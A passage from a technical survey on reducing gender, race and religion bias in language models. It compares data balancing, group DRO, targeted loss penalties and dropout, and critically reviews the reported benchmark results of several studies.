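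Group DRO is still used, but much of the recent work measures accuracy rather than social bias. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) treats group DRO with early stopping as the method's strongest form on CivilComments. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) applies group DRO to groups of tokens in language models that recommend products, so that the models rely less on the wording of the instructions and more on the user's history.

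For larger models, *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats each source of fine-tuning data as a group. It identifies two obstacles: the worst-performing source can change during training, and methods that track these changes can be too slow or too hard to fit into existing training software. Improving accuracy on some groups can also reduce it on others. In one test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO corrected about half of the errors on the rare groups but reduced accuracy on the common ones.

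### RobustDebias

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, applied the idea to stereotypes. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models to predict hidden group terms, such as "dads", in sentences from HolisticBias, a collection of templates that combine descriptions with words for people. The main data set had 157,076 sentences about gender, race or religion.

RobustDebias uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to sort sentences into six groups based on the language model's representations. It does not use group labels directly, but errors in reconstructing a sentence count for more if its type of bias is rare in the data. The language model then trains on the six largest losses in a group. The paper describes this step as an average across groups in one place and as the worst group's loss in another, so anyone repeating the experiment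 would have to choose between them.

The table gives the results for BERT on the main data set. The ideal score is 50 for StereoSet stereotypes and CrowS-Pairs, and zero for SEAT. The version without bias types uses the same kind of autoencoder but gives every sentence equal weight.

| Training | Language modelling score | StereoSet stereotype score | SEAT, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
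|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.78 | 59.15 | 0.62 | 57.65 | 64.95 |
| Group DRO | 84.67 | 59.75 | 0.57 | 57.25 | 62.86 |
| Autoencoder without bias types | 85.75 | 53.32 | 0.27 | 53.14 | 52.22 |
| RobustDebias | 85.35 | 52.25 | 0.25 | 52.25 | 50.89 |

RobustDebias lowered the StereoSet score by 6.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without damaging language modelling. The autoencoder without bias types lowered it by 5.8 points, so most of the improvement came from training on difficult sentences. Training on these sentences may reduce bias because a group term has a high loss when the model assigns it a low probability in that context, as it would if the sentence contradicted a stereotype.

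Standard group DRO did little for BERT, perhaps because it grouped sentences by type of bias. Equalising the loss between sentences about gender and sentences about religion does not require the model to treat women and men equally. Gandhi and colleagues say that RobustDebias needs no word lists, but it needs a label for each sentence's type of bias, and HolisticBias comes from a list of 594 descriptions.

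The published numbers need independent replication. Gandhi and colleagues also tested two larger data sets, one adding three common types of bias and the other three rare types. For BERT, each of the seven training methods has a stereotype score on the rare-type data set that is 1.0396 times its score on the main one, to within 0.01 points. The language modelling scores all differ by a factor of 1.03. Separate training runs should not produce such a regular pattern, so the results on the rare-type data set can't count as additional evidence.

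The main text reports one fine-tuning run per model, while the appendix describes the results as averages over five random seeds. The main comparisons also leave out the untreated models and two simpler remedies, CDA and higher dropout, so they don't show whether RobustDebias is better than either remedy.

### Choosing a method and a regulariser

| Situation | Data method | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|
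| The smallest combination of group and label still has plenty of varied examples | Subsample every combination to the same size | Usual settings |
| Subsampling would leave too few examples | Weight or resample each combination | Early stopping |
| The largest combination is many times the size of the smallest | Subsample part of the way, then weight or resample | Early stopping |
| Fixed weights make another group worse | Group DRO | Early stopping |
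| A language model trains for only a few passes and its loss stays well above zero | Weight or resample | Usual settings, with a check after each pass |

How much data is enough depends on the task, but the roughly 90 biographies per combination in Han and colleagues' most balanced data set were too few. Subsampling is also safer for a developer who lacks the resources to tune the regularisation.

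Early stopping is the best regulariser to try first with weighted text, because experiments with BERT directly support it. The developer should stop training when accuracy for the worst group is highest, which requires group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues used average validation accuracy instead, the worst group's accuracy fell by 17.2 points with reweighting and 10.4 with subsampling.

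A stronger L2 penalty is worth testing if a classifier still reaches almost zero training loss, but its success with images is no reason to expect the same with text. Raising dropout does not preserve the effect of importance weights.

The developer should also check every group's predictions after weighting, including groups that were doing well. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that, in logistic regression, weighting raised the rate of positive predictions for groups that started with low rates and lowered it for groups that started with high ones. The reductions were largest in small groups. If a positive prediction means a job interview, weighting could take interviews away from a small group that the developer meant to protect.

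## Loss penalties that target differences between groups

Unlike dropout and weight decay, a targeted penalty requires the developer to specify which groups to compare and usually which words stand for them. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on words or labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}$ grows as the model treats the groups more differently. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is unrelated to weight decay, and setting it to zero gives plain fine-tuning.

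Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method at a later stage of training. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, they put fairness constraints on reward models, which score a language model's answers while it learns from human preferences. They proved that fairness in the reward model carries over to the language model.

### The equalising penalty

The simplest bias term compares the probabilities of paired words, such as "she" and "he", at each position in the text:

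$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|\log\frac{p(f_i)}{p(m_i)}\right|$$

where $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the female and male words in pair $i$, and $G$ is the number of pairs. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", a model gives "she" a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10. The ratio is 4, and its log is 1.39. If the model also gives "woman" 0.002 and "man" 0.001, that pair contributes 0.69. The average is 1.04, so a strength of 0.5 adds 0.52 to the loss. The penalty depends only on ratios, so an improbable pair can matter as much as "she" and "he".

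Unlike the squared penalty in the earlier one-weight model, the absolute value can remove an association completely. In corpus B, where 80% of nurses are "she", the data pull the weight upward with a force of $0.8-P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})$. The absolute penalty pulls it back with a constant force of $\lambda$, so the two balance at

$$P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})=0.8-\lambda$$

A strength of 0.1 gives 0.70, and any strength of 0.3 or more gives exactly 0.50.

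### The penalty and CDA on the same text

Qian and colleagues tested this penalty on the newspaper model in which CDA had roughly halved occupation bias. They also generated 10,000 documents with each model and measured how unevenly neutral words occurred near male and female words. Both bias scores in the table are average absolute log ratios, so zero is best.

| Training | Occupation bias | Bias in generated text | Male words per female word | Perplexity |
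|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.447 | 0.531 | 1.415 | 117.8 |
| CDA | 0.703 | 0.208 | 1.037 | 118.0 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.111 | 0.492 | 1.445 | 118.6 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.000 | 0.312 | 1.252 | 120.3 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.000 | 0.218 | 1.049 | 121.0 |
| CDA and penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.000 | 0.205 | 1.012 | 118.0 |

The weakest penalty removed 92% of the occupation bias but only 7% of the bias in generated text. The occupation score uses almost the same formula as the penalty and the same list of word pairs, so a score near zero was expected. Generated text is a more independent test, and on it the penalty had to be 100 times as strong as the weakest one to roughly match CDA.

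Combining the methods gave the best bias scores and avoided the rise in perplexity. This makes sense because in text balanced with CDA, the ordinary loss and the penalty favour the same predictions. In generated text, however, the combination was barely better than CDA alone (0.205 against 0.208). Adding the penalty helped mainly by removing the occupation bias that CDA had left. Qian and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to fine-tuning a modern model.

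### Where the penalty should apply

A penalty that makes words for different groups equally likely at every position also penalises correct predictions. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about a little girl who is a famous "actress" or "actor". The word "girl" already indicates the gender, so making the two words equally likely only damages the model's language ability.

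Their version applies the penalty only after a word with a stereotypical association, such as "programmer", and only if no group term has appeared before it. It also compares the probabilities of whole sentences that differ in gender, and the model's predictions of stereotyped words in male and female versions of the same context. They trained GPT-2 on 13,995 sentence pairs made with CDA. Training changed only a prefix, a set of numbers that influences the model like extra words at the start of its prompt.

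GPT-2's StereoSet stereotype score was 62.6 on the fill-in-the-gap items. Training the prefix on the swapped sentences without penalties lowered it by 1.6 points to 61.0, and adding the penalties lowered it by a further 5.3 points to 55.7. The language modelling score fell only slightly, from 92.0 to 91.4.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 46.8. An untrained prefix also raised it to 46.8, and the training sentences came from news commentary, so the penalties may not account for the whole increase. When the researchers updated the whole model with the same losses, perplexity reached 63.8 and the stereotype score fell only to 61.6.

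They also read 100 sentences written by the model with the trained prefix. Twelve contained gender errors, such as "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign", compared with seven from the original GPT-2. The model no longer linked jobs to a gender, but it still sometimes described women in terms of their husbands and rarely described men in terms of their wives, a storytelling stereotype that a penalty on individual words doesn't remove.

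### Methods that act on attention

Hate-speech classifiers can react to a single word and neglect the rest of the sentence. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, discourage this with a penalty called EAR, which favours attention spread widely over the sentence. Because it uses no information about groups, EAR is strictly a generic regulariser. It measures the spread for each token by its entropy:

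$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. If a token pays 97% of its attention to itself and 1% to each of three others, the entropy is 0.17. An even division gives 1.39. EAR averages the entropy over the tokens in each layer, adds up the layers, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the loss. Before this calculation, it averages the attention heads and flattens the result, which would change the two figures to 1.28 and 1.39. A developer who omits that step can't reuse the published penalty strength.

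The table shows results for BERT on English tweets about women. The first score is the AUC on template sentences, calculated separately for each identity term and then averaged. The second is the F1 score for hateful tweets in the ordinary test set. The list-based penalty, SOC, reduces the influence of listed identity terms on the classifier's decision.

| Training | AUC, template sentences | F1, ordinary tweets |
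|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| SOC, full list of 24 terms | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| SOC without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 43.7 |
| EAR | 80.1 | 70.8 |

Removing two words from SOC's list made it worse than no penalty. EAR improved the AUC without lowering accuracy on ordinary tweets. On a second English data set, it also raised the AUC, from 69.4 to 74.3. The Italian results are uninformative because plain BERT (47.3) and EAR (48.6) both fell below 50, the AUC that random scoring would give.

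Attention entropy can also help a developer extend a word list. A classifier fine-tuned without EAR may rely too much on the words with the lowest average entropy, which for the English tweets included "girls" and "stupid". Attanasio and colleagues warn that such a list is a starting point and may miss important terms.

Equalising attention can destroy a model's ability to predict words. Shrestha and Srinivasan tested an earlier method, AttenD, which trains BERT to divide its attention equally between paired group terms. The model lost its preference for "he" or "she", and their bias score fell by 99.7%. But its loss on hidden words rose from 0.474 to 10.8, which is worse than the loss of about 10.3 that guessing evenly among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would give.

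Haque, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation*, change the network instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Despite its name, their method, CrAWD, shrinks attention weights and leaves the size of the trained weights alone. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the input and, separately, a short list of sensitive words such as "he" and "she".
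2. An added layer calculates how strongly each input token attends to each word on the list.
3. The layer multiplies the largest 40% of these attention weights by 0.2, so a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.10.
4. The model combines the layer's output with its ordinary representation of the input and makes its prediction.

The table compares CrAWD with plain fine-tuning on the online biographies. WEAT is the word-level test that SEAT is based on, and the other bias score reflects how often the model's text contains gendered words. Lower values are better throughout.

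| Model | Training | Gendered words | WEAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Plain | 0.860 | 0.582 | 15.4 |
| | CrAWD | 0.340 | 0.194 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 0.895 | 0.640 | 19.9 |
| | CrAWD | 0.550 | 0.639 | 47.0 |

Perplexity more than doubled in Llama 3, while the WEAT score stayed the same. Using fewer gendered words also doesn't necessarily mean treating groups more equally, since a model can avoid "he" and "she" and still describe nurses and surgeons differently.

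Results were better in other tests. On online comments, CrAWD gave a lower WEAT score than plain fine-tuning in all six models tested, over five runs each. In a BERT classifier for racial hate speech, it cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.181 to 0.042 and raised accuracy from 94.4% to 97.2%.

It is unclear whether shrinking attention caused these improvements. The ordinary representation, with whatever bias it contains, still reaches the output. The comparison also lacks a model with the extra layer but no shrinking, which would separate the effect of the shrinking from that of the added parameters.

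### Steering towards a chosen distribution

An equalising penalty assumes that the right split is 50:50. Shrestha and Srinivasan let the developer choose another target. For each of 225 jobs, they put 11 pairs of gendered words into sentences such as "My sister works as a nurse" and converted the model's association scores into a male and a female share. The penalty is half the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

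$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g q(g)\log\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

where $q(g)$ is the target share for gender $g$ and $p(g)$ is the model's share. In the United States, women are 92% of dental assistants. If a model's female share for that job is 70%, the penalty is 0.073 with the real-world target and 0.044 with an even split. The first pushes the share up and the second pushes it down.

The even split was easy to reach, as the reduction of more than 98% reported earlier shows, but matching real-world figures was harder. Male-dominated jobs usually started furthest from their targets and could outweigh the others in training, so the researchers developed an adaptive penalty. It divides the penalty for each category of job (male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced) by that category's running average, then gives less weight to categories with erratic results.

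The adaptive penalty raised the loss on hidden words by 12% to 56%, depending on the model and the test text. Adding a second loss, for predicting words in the training sentences, reduced that rise to between 5% and 28%. The table gives the fall in the overall bias score, followed by the rise in loss on one of the test texts.

| Model | Adaptive penalty | Adaptive penalty and word-prediction loss | Plain penalty |
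|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66% / 20% | 60% / 7% | 64% / 7% |
| BERT-base | 67% / 17% | 67% / 10% | 65% / 7% |
| BERT-large | 60% / 56% | 65% / 28% | 61% / 15% |

The plain penalty, which weights all jobs equally, reduced bias nearly as much as the adaptive one and did less damage, even without the second loss. But its progress was uneven. In BERT-base, the distance from real-world figures for female-dominated jobs rose by 10%, although it was initially small. A developer could therefore start with the plain penalty and use the adaptive one only if a category falls behind the others.

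These results are more convincing than most because they are averages over five seeds, and the models were tested on jobs and sentence templates they had not seen in training. But the gendered words were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect extends to names or other signals of gender.

Shrestha and Srinivasan report no bias relative to an even split for the Llama and Qwen models. This is probably because their measure uses the loss on a whole sentence. If that loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, and a model gives "she" four times the probability of "he" in a seven-token sentence, the average losses differ by only $(\ln 4)/7$, or 0.20. The formula converts this to a 55:45 split. Görge and colleagues did find a clear gender skew when a Llama model completed phrases about jobs.

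### Equal shares or real-world shares?

Shrestha and Srinivasan defend real-world targets for uses where accuracy matters, such as fact-checking, or health advice that depends on age or sex. They also warn that real-world figures often reflect systemic inequality, and that American figures may not suit other countries.

The case for accuracy is strongest when a model describes a population, and weaker when it writes about a person whose gender it doesn't know. A model that chose pronouns for dental assistants at the real-world rate would be right 85% of the time, against 50% with an even split. But it would call 92% of the men "she" and only 8% of the women "he", while an even split would be wrong about half of each group.

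This trade-off is avoidable, because a model can output the fact that 92% of dental assistants are women and still use "they" for a particular one. An even gender split or neutral wording is therefore the better default for text about unspecified people, while answers about the workforce should use real figures.

Neither target guarantees fair decisions. For a CV screener, the penalty should compare error rates on CVs instead.

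### HEIMAT

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, replace the fixed word list with words the model suggests. The first stage of their method, HEIMAT, gives the model prompts about social situations, collects its most probable completions, and asks it for related demographic terms. This produces sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The second stage fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the predictions from their mean.

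HEIMAT aims for equal social group associations, so that "nurse" is as likely after "this young woman" as after "this young man". The equalising penalty aims for equal neutral associations instead.

The table shows the results for BERT. The ideal bias score is 50, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which higher scores are better.

| Training | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | GLUE |
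|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 58.0 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 79.2 |
| CDA | 56.1 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 78.3 |
| HEIMAT | 50.0 | 47.5 | 52.7 | 79.1 |

HEIMAT came closer to the ideal than CDA on all three bias scores, with almost no change on GLUE. These results are promising, but developers usually fine-tune BERT again for each GLUE task, which could repair or hide damage to its word predictions. Measuring the loss on ordinary text as well would help detect such damage.

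Making predictions identical across groups can also remove harmless knowledge. Lan and colleagues point out that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be in churches, and that their method cannot distinguish such associations from harmful ones.

### Groups and words outside the list

A penalty that equalises every listed word pair can still miss bias elsewhere. Qian and colleagues note that "pregnant" has no male counterpart, so a method based on word pairs can't treat it properly.

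In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) show how much coverage may matter. They studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. They asked a model with 8 billion weights questions that the context didn't answer, and scored how often it chose the stereotyped person over the other one, with zero being the best score.

| Training | Terms compared | Average bias, 11 categories | Bias about age |
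|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.171 | 0.465 |
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 0.030 | 0.118 |
| With log-ratio penalty | The two possible answers | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| With Jensen–Shannon penalty | The two answers and a lexicon of 159 groups of terms | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Plain fine-tuning on correct answers produced most of the improvement, and the log-ratio penalty added little. The Jensen–Shannon penalty did much better, but it also covered many more words, which may explain the difference better than the formula does. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be elsewhere. Even after treatment, bias varied with the settings used to generate text, so a developer should test a diffusion model with the settings that users will have.

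Reducing one type of bias can increase another. Lan and colleagues applied HEIMAT only to gender and race, then measured bias in other categories. BERT's religion score went from 71.4 to 43.8, passing the ideal of 50, while its age score rose from 55.2 to 63.2. In a French model, the disability score rose from 62.1 to 77.3. These categories have few test items, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

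*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. It tested four methods on ten models, each time targeting gender, profession, race or religion. The icat score improved significantly for the targeted type of bias in 20.6% of cases, and fell significantly for the other types in 31.5%. Because icat also measures language ability, some of those falls may reflect a loss of that ability instead of stronger stereotypes. All four methods were applied after training. The closest to a targeted penalty was BiasEdit, which edits a model's weights using a loss that equalises stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. It lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied more than those of the other three methods.

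### Choosing the strength

A penalty strength that works with one formula may be far too weak or too strong with another. Saito and colleagues used a strength of 1 for the log-ratio penalty and 30 for the Jensen–Shannon version. For a split of 80:20 between two words, the log ratio is 1.39, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split is 0.051. Multiplying the divergence by 30 gives 1.52, which makes the two penalties similar in size.

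Developers often choose the strength of the penalty using the same test they later cite as evidence that it worked. Wang and Demberg picked the combination of weights with the highest icat score on StereoSet's validation items, then reported StereoSet as a main result. The reported results used different items, but the style of the test and its idea of a stereotype were the same. Wang and Demberg's CrowS-Pairs score, which fell from 56.9 to 51.5, is a more independent check.

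Haque and colleagues used WEAT and perplexity to choose CrAWD's settings, and WEAT was also one of their main measures of success. This is risky, as the results for Llama 2 show.

| Attention weights multiplied by | WEAT | Gendered words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.579 | 0.315 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.176 | 15.2 |
| 0.2 (chosen) | 0.194 | 0.340 | 22.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.341 | 0.125 | 19.3 |
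| 0.4 | 0.421 | 0.410 | 22.2 |

Removing these weights altogether returned WEAT almost to the 0.582 of plain fine-tuning. If shrinking the weights reduced bias, removing them should have helped at least as much as multiplying them by 0.2. This irregular pattern suggests that the scores depended largely on chance, so choosing the lowest WEAT score would exaggerate the method's benefit.

A safer procedure is to divide the word pairs into three sets before training. The developer uses one set in the penalty, another to choose the penalty's strength, and the third in the final test, which also includes a downstream measure not used in tuning. When choosing the strength, the developer should also consider the loss on ordinary text, including sentences such as the one about the girl and the actress, where the context already makes the gender clear.

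## Experiments that compare balancing with dropout directly

Four studies applied both a data-based method for reducing bias and a general-purpose regulariser to the same kind of language model. They applied these at different stages of training, and only two did so during fine-tuning.

| Study | Models | Change to the data | Change to the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | BERT Large, ALBERT Large | CDA, in pre-training from scratch | More dropout, in extra pre-training |
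| Meade and colleagues | BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | CDA, in extra pre-training | More dropout, in extra pre-training |
| *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* | BERT | CDA, in fine-tuning | More dropout, in fine-tuning |
| Lee and Chung | KcBERT, a Korean BERT | Equal word counts and replaced words, in fine-tuning | Dropout and L2, in fine-tuning |

The models all date from 2018 to 2020, and the largest English one, BERT Large, has 334 million weights.

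### Pre-training: Webster and colleagues

Webster and colleagues took the public BERT Large model, already pre-trained for a million steps, and trained it for 100,000 more with higher dropout. For CDA, they trained a new model from scratch for a million steps on Wikipedia text and swapped copies of it. The dropout run took 3.5 hours on their hardware and the CDA run took 36. They did the same with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT whose layers share weights.

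They measured bias in five ways, with zero as the best score on each. The first used coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. They correlated the model's tendency to link "she" to a profession with the share of women in that profession in the United States. For the second, they checked whether a model that rates how similar sentences are scores "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and correlated the difference in scores with the same shares. For the online biographies, they measured how steeply the gap in true positive rates rises with the share of women. The last two measures count the words that the model predicts significantly more often for one gender, after either gendered nouns or first names.

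| Measure | BERT: public | Dropout | CDA | ALBERT: public | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Similarity, correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies, slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gendered predictions, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gendered predictions, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
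| Coreference, accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Similarity, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Biographies, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Neither remedy was better overall. In BERT, dropout did better on coreference and CDA did much better on sentence similarity. In ALBERT, CDA did better on both.

The biographies test is the only one here that uses real text, and neither remedy reduced the slope in either model. Webster and colleagues caution that the data set contains wrong labels, and that to be equally accurate for women and men, a classifier may need to know that people describe them differently. Even so, this test is the closest to screening CVs, and its results give a developer no reason to expect an improvement from either remedy.

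Dropout reduced BERT's accuracy more than CDA did. BERT's similarity score with dropout, 0.82, is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, which suggests that one run failed. Four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.54 would give almost exactly these figures. ALBERT's makers released it without dropout, and adding dropout at a rate of 0.05 lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Webster and colleagues concluded that developers should not remove dropout from a model's configuration.

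The dropout figures for BERT come from whichever of nine combinations of rates did best on the same bias measures that the paper reports. Choosing the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates an improvement, but probably not by much here. The coreference correlation fell by 0.27. With a standard deviation of 0.08 across five runs, the lowest of nine equally good settings would score only about 0.05 below their average. A bigger weakness is that the paper has no control with the same amount of extra training.

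The coreference system also kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so that result doesn't show how well either remedy would work under full fine-tuning.

#### Names that the word list missed

The swap list for CDA contained gendered nouns and pronouns but no first names. In BERT, CDA reduced gendered predictions after nouns from 1.0 to 0.1, but those after names only from 3.4 to 3.1. Dropout, which needs no list, reduced both. In ALBERT, however, gendered predictions after names increased with both remedies, so dropout does not reliably cover the words that a list leaves out.

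When Webster and colleagues tested an incomplete list, which covered only names beginning with A to M, they also compared three ways of choosing the replacement name. The table gives the number of gendered predictions per template.

| Words tested | Untreated | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A to M (on the list) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N to Z (not on the list) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
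| Gendered nouns (not on the list) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Replacing "Maria" with another woman's name improved results on the listed names as much as replacing it with a man's name, even though it does not balance the genders. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from mixing up the names or from the extra training, not from balancing.

The success of random replacement is harder to explain. The training data also kept the original sentences, so replacing each name with one of the opposite gender splits every context evenly between genders, while random replacement leaves about three quarters of the names with their original gender. Webster and colleagues suggest that random replacement weakens the link between a context and the general concept of gender, but this doesn't explain why the more even split did worse.

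#### Resistance to relearning

Webster and colleagues then measured gender correlation in the three BERT models as the models learned the similarity task. The correlation stayed lower in both treated models than in the public one, which the researchers describe as resistance to relearning. Treated models also start with weaker associations, however, and that may be the only reason their final correlation is lower.

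The CDA model stayed as accurate as the public model however many layers Webster and colleagues froze, and its gender correlation was lower than the dropout model's. Freezing layers made the dropout model less accurate, from which they infer that higher dropout had removed some useful features along with the gendered ones.

#### How much the starting model matters

Because the CDA model was new, it differed from the public BERT in its random starting weights as well as its data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured how much that can matter by pre-training 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, then training five coreference systems on each. The correlation with the share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

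The 25 copies' scores, each averaged over five systems, had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Two untreated models would therefore typically differ by about 0.16, more than the 0.12 difference between Webster and colleagues' CDA model and the public BERT. The copies were of the smaller BERT-base, so the figure may not apply exactly to BERT Large. The fall from 0.50 to 0.12 in ALBERT is harder to attribute to chance.

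*The MultiBERTs* also gives better evidence that CDA works, because it compares every copy of the model before and after 50,000 extra training steps on swapped text. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p = 0.001$), and accuracy on the test sentences barely changed. Another 25 models trained on swapped text from the start averaged 0.192, which was not significantly better than continued training ($p = 0.13$). The experiment did not test dropout. It also had no control trained for 50,000 extra steps on ordinary text, but those steps added only 2.5% to each model's training.

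### Extra pre-training: Meade and colleagues

Meade and colleagues compared the two remedies more evenly. For each remedy, they started from the same public models and trained them for 2,000 more steps, with 512 examples per step, on a tenth of English Wikipedia. One version trained on text with swapped copies, and the other on ordinary text with higher dropout.

The results for GPT-2 were very similar. The SEAT scores below are average effect sizes, where zero is ideal, and the ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50%.

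| Measure for GPT-2 | Original | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| SEAT, race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| SEAT, religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.9% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| Language modelling score | 91.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Perplexity | 30.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 |

Both remedies made the SEAT score for gender about four times as high but reduced the scores for race and religion by well over half. The CrowS-Pairs religion scores correspond to 66 of the 105 items without either remedy, 54 with one and 55 with the other.

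CDA and dropout also had similar effects on the six gender tests behind the SEAT average. CDA changed the six effect sizes by an average of 0.55, but the CDA and dropout models differed by an average of only 0.01. In a test of maths and arts words, for example, the effect size went from −0.02 to 0.90 with CDA and 0.87 with dropout.

Swapping "he" and "she" had almost the same effect as randomly switching off parts of the network. Both runs included 2,000 steps of training on Wikipedia, which is a more likely explanation than coincidence. This is an inference, because the published tables include no model that had the same extra training with ordinary text and default dropout. If it is right, such a model would also have a gender SEAT score of about 0.48 and a religion score of about 0.14, and neither remedy would have caused most of the change.

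Meade and colleagues suggest that extra training on Wikipedia may explain why BERT became slightly better at predicting text with both remedies. GPT-2 became worse, which is odd because the test text also came from Wikipedia. The training procedure may have damaged GPT-2 in some way unrelated to bias.

The table shows StereoSet results for the other models, averaged over three random seeds for the treated models. The ideal stereotype score is 50.

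| Model | Gender stereotype score: original | CDA | Dropout | Language modelling score: original | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| ALBERT | 59.9 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 77.5 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

CDA and dropout produce similar language modelling scores in every model, including ALBERT, where both lowered the score by more than 11 points. ALBERT's lower stereotype scores are not an improvement, because its icat score, which combines the stereotype and language modelling scores, falls from 71.9 to 67.6 with CDA and to 66.1 with dropout.

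However, the stereotype scores don't always match. In RoBERTa, CDA lowered the score by 2.3 points and dropout lowered it by 0.1, a gap much larger than the differences between seeds. If the dropout run serves as a rough control for the extra training, CDA had an effect of its own in RoBERTa and perhaps a small one in BERT. In GPT-2, CDA's score was about one point worse than dropout's.

Dropout again reduced performance on later tasks more than CDA did. After fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, the average score fell by 1.5 points in BERT, 5.7 in ALBERT and 2.1 in RoBERTa with dropout, compared with 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3 with CDA. The largest drop was in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where ALBERT's score fell from 55.5 to 12.4 with dropout and to 53.1 with CDA. GPT-2 scored slightly higher on GLUE with either method than with neither.

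In *FairPy*, Viswanath and Zhang (2023) reported results that they thought contradicted these. They retrained GPT-2 and BERT with dropout, and the gender effect size on a test like SEAT fell from 1.15 to 0.80 for GPT-2 and from 1.13 to 0.68 for BERT. But they retrained on Yelp reviews with swapped gender terms, so their "dropout" models had received both dropout and data balancing. The StereoSet score also moved further from the ideal of 50 in both models.

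One of Viswanath and Zhang's figures seems to be a mistake. They give GPT-2 a CrowS-Pairs gender score of 63.81% after retraining, but no whole number of the 262 gender items gives that percentage, whereas 67 of the 105 religion items does.

### Fine-tuning: the cost on gendered examples

In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Masahiro Kaneko, Danushka Bollegala and Naoaki Okazaki applied both balancing and dropout while fine-tuning BERT on the nine GLUE tasks. They examined whether average scores hide how much these methods reduce performance, because many test examples contain no words that either method would affect. They did not measure how much bias either method removed.

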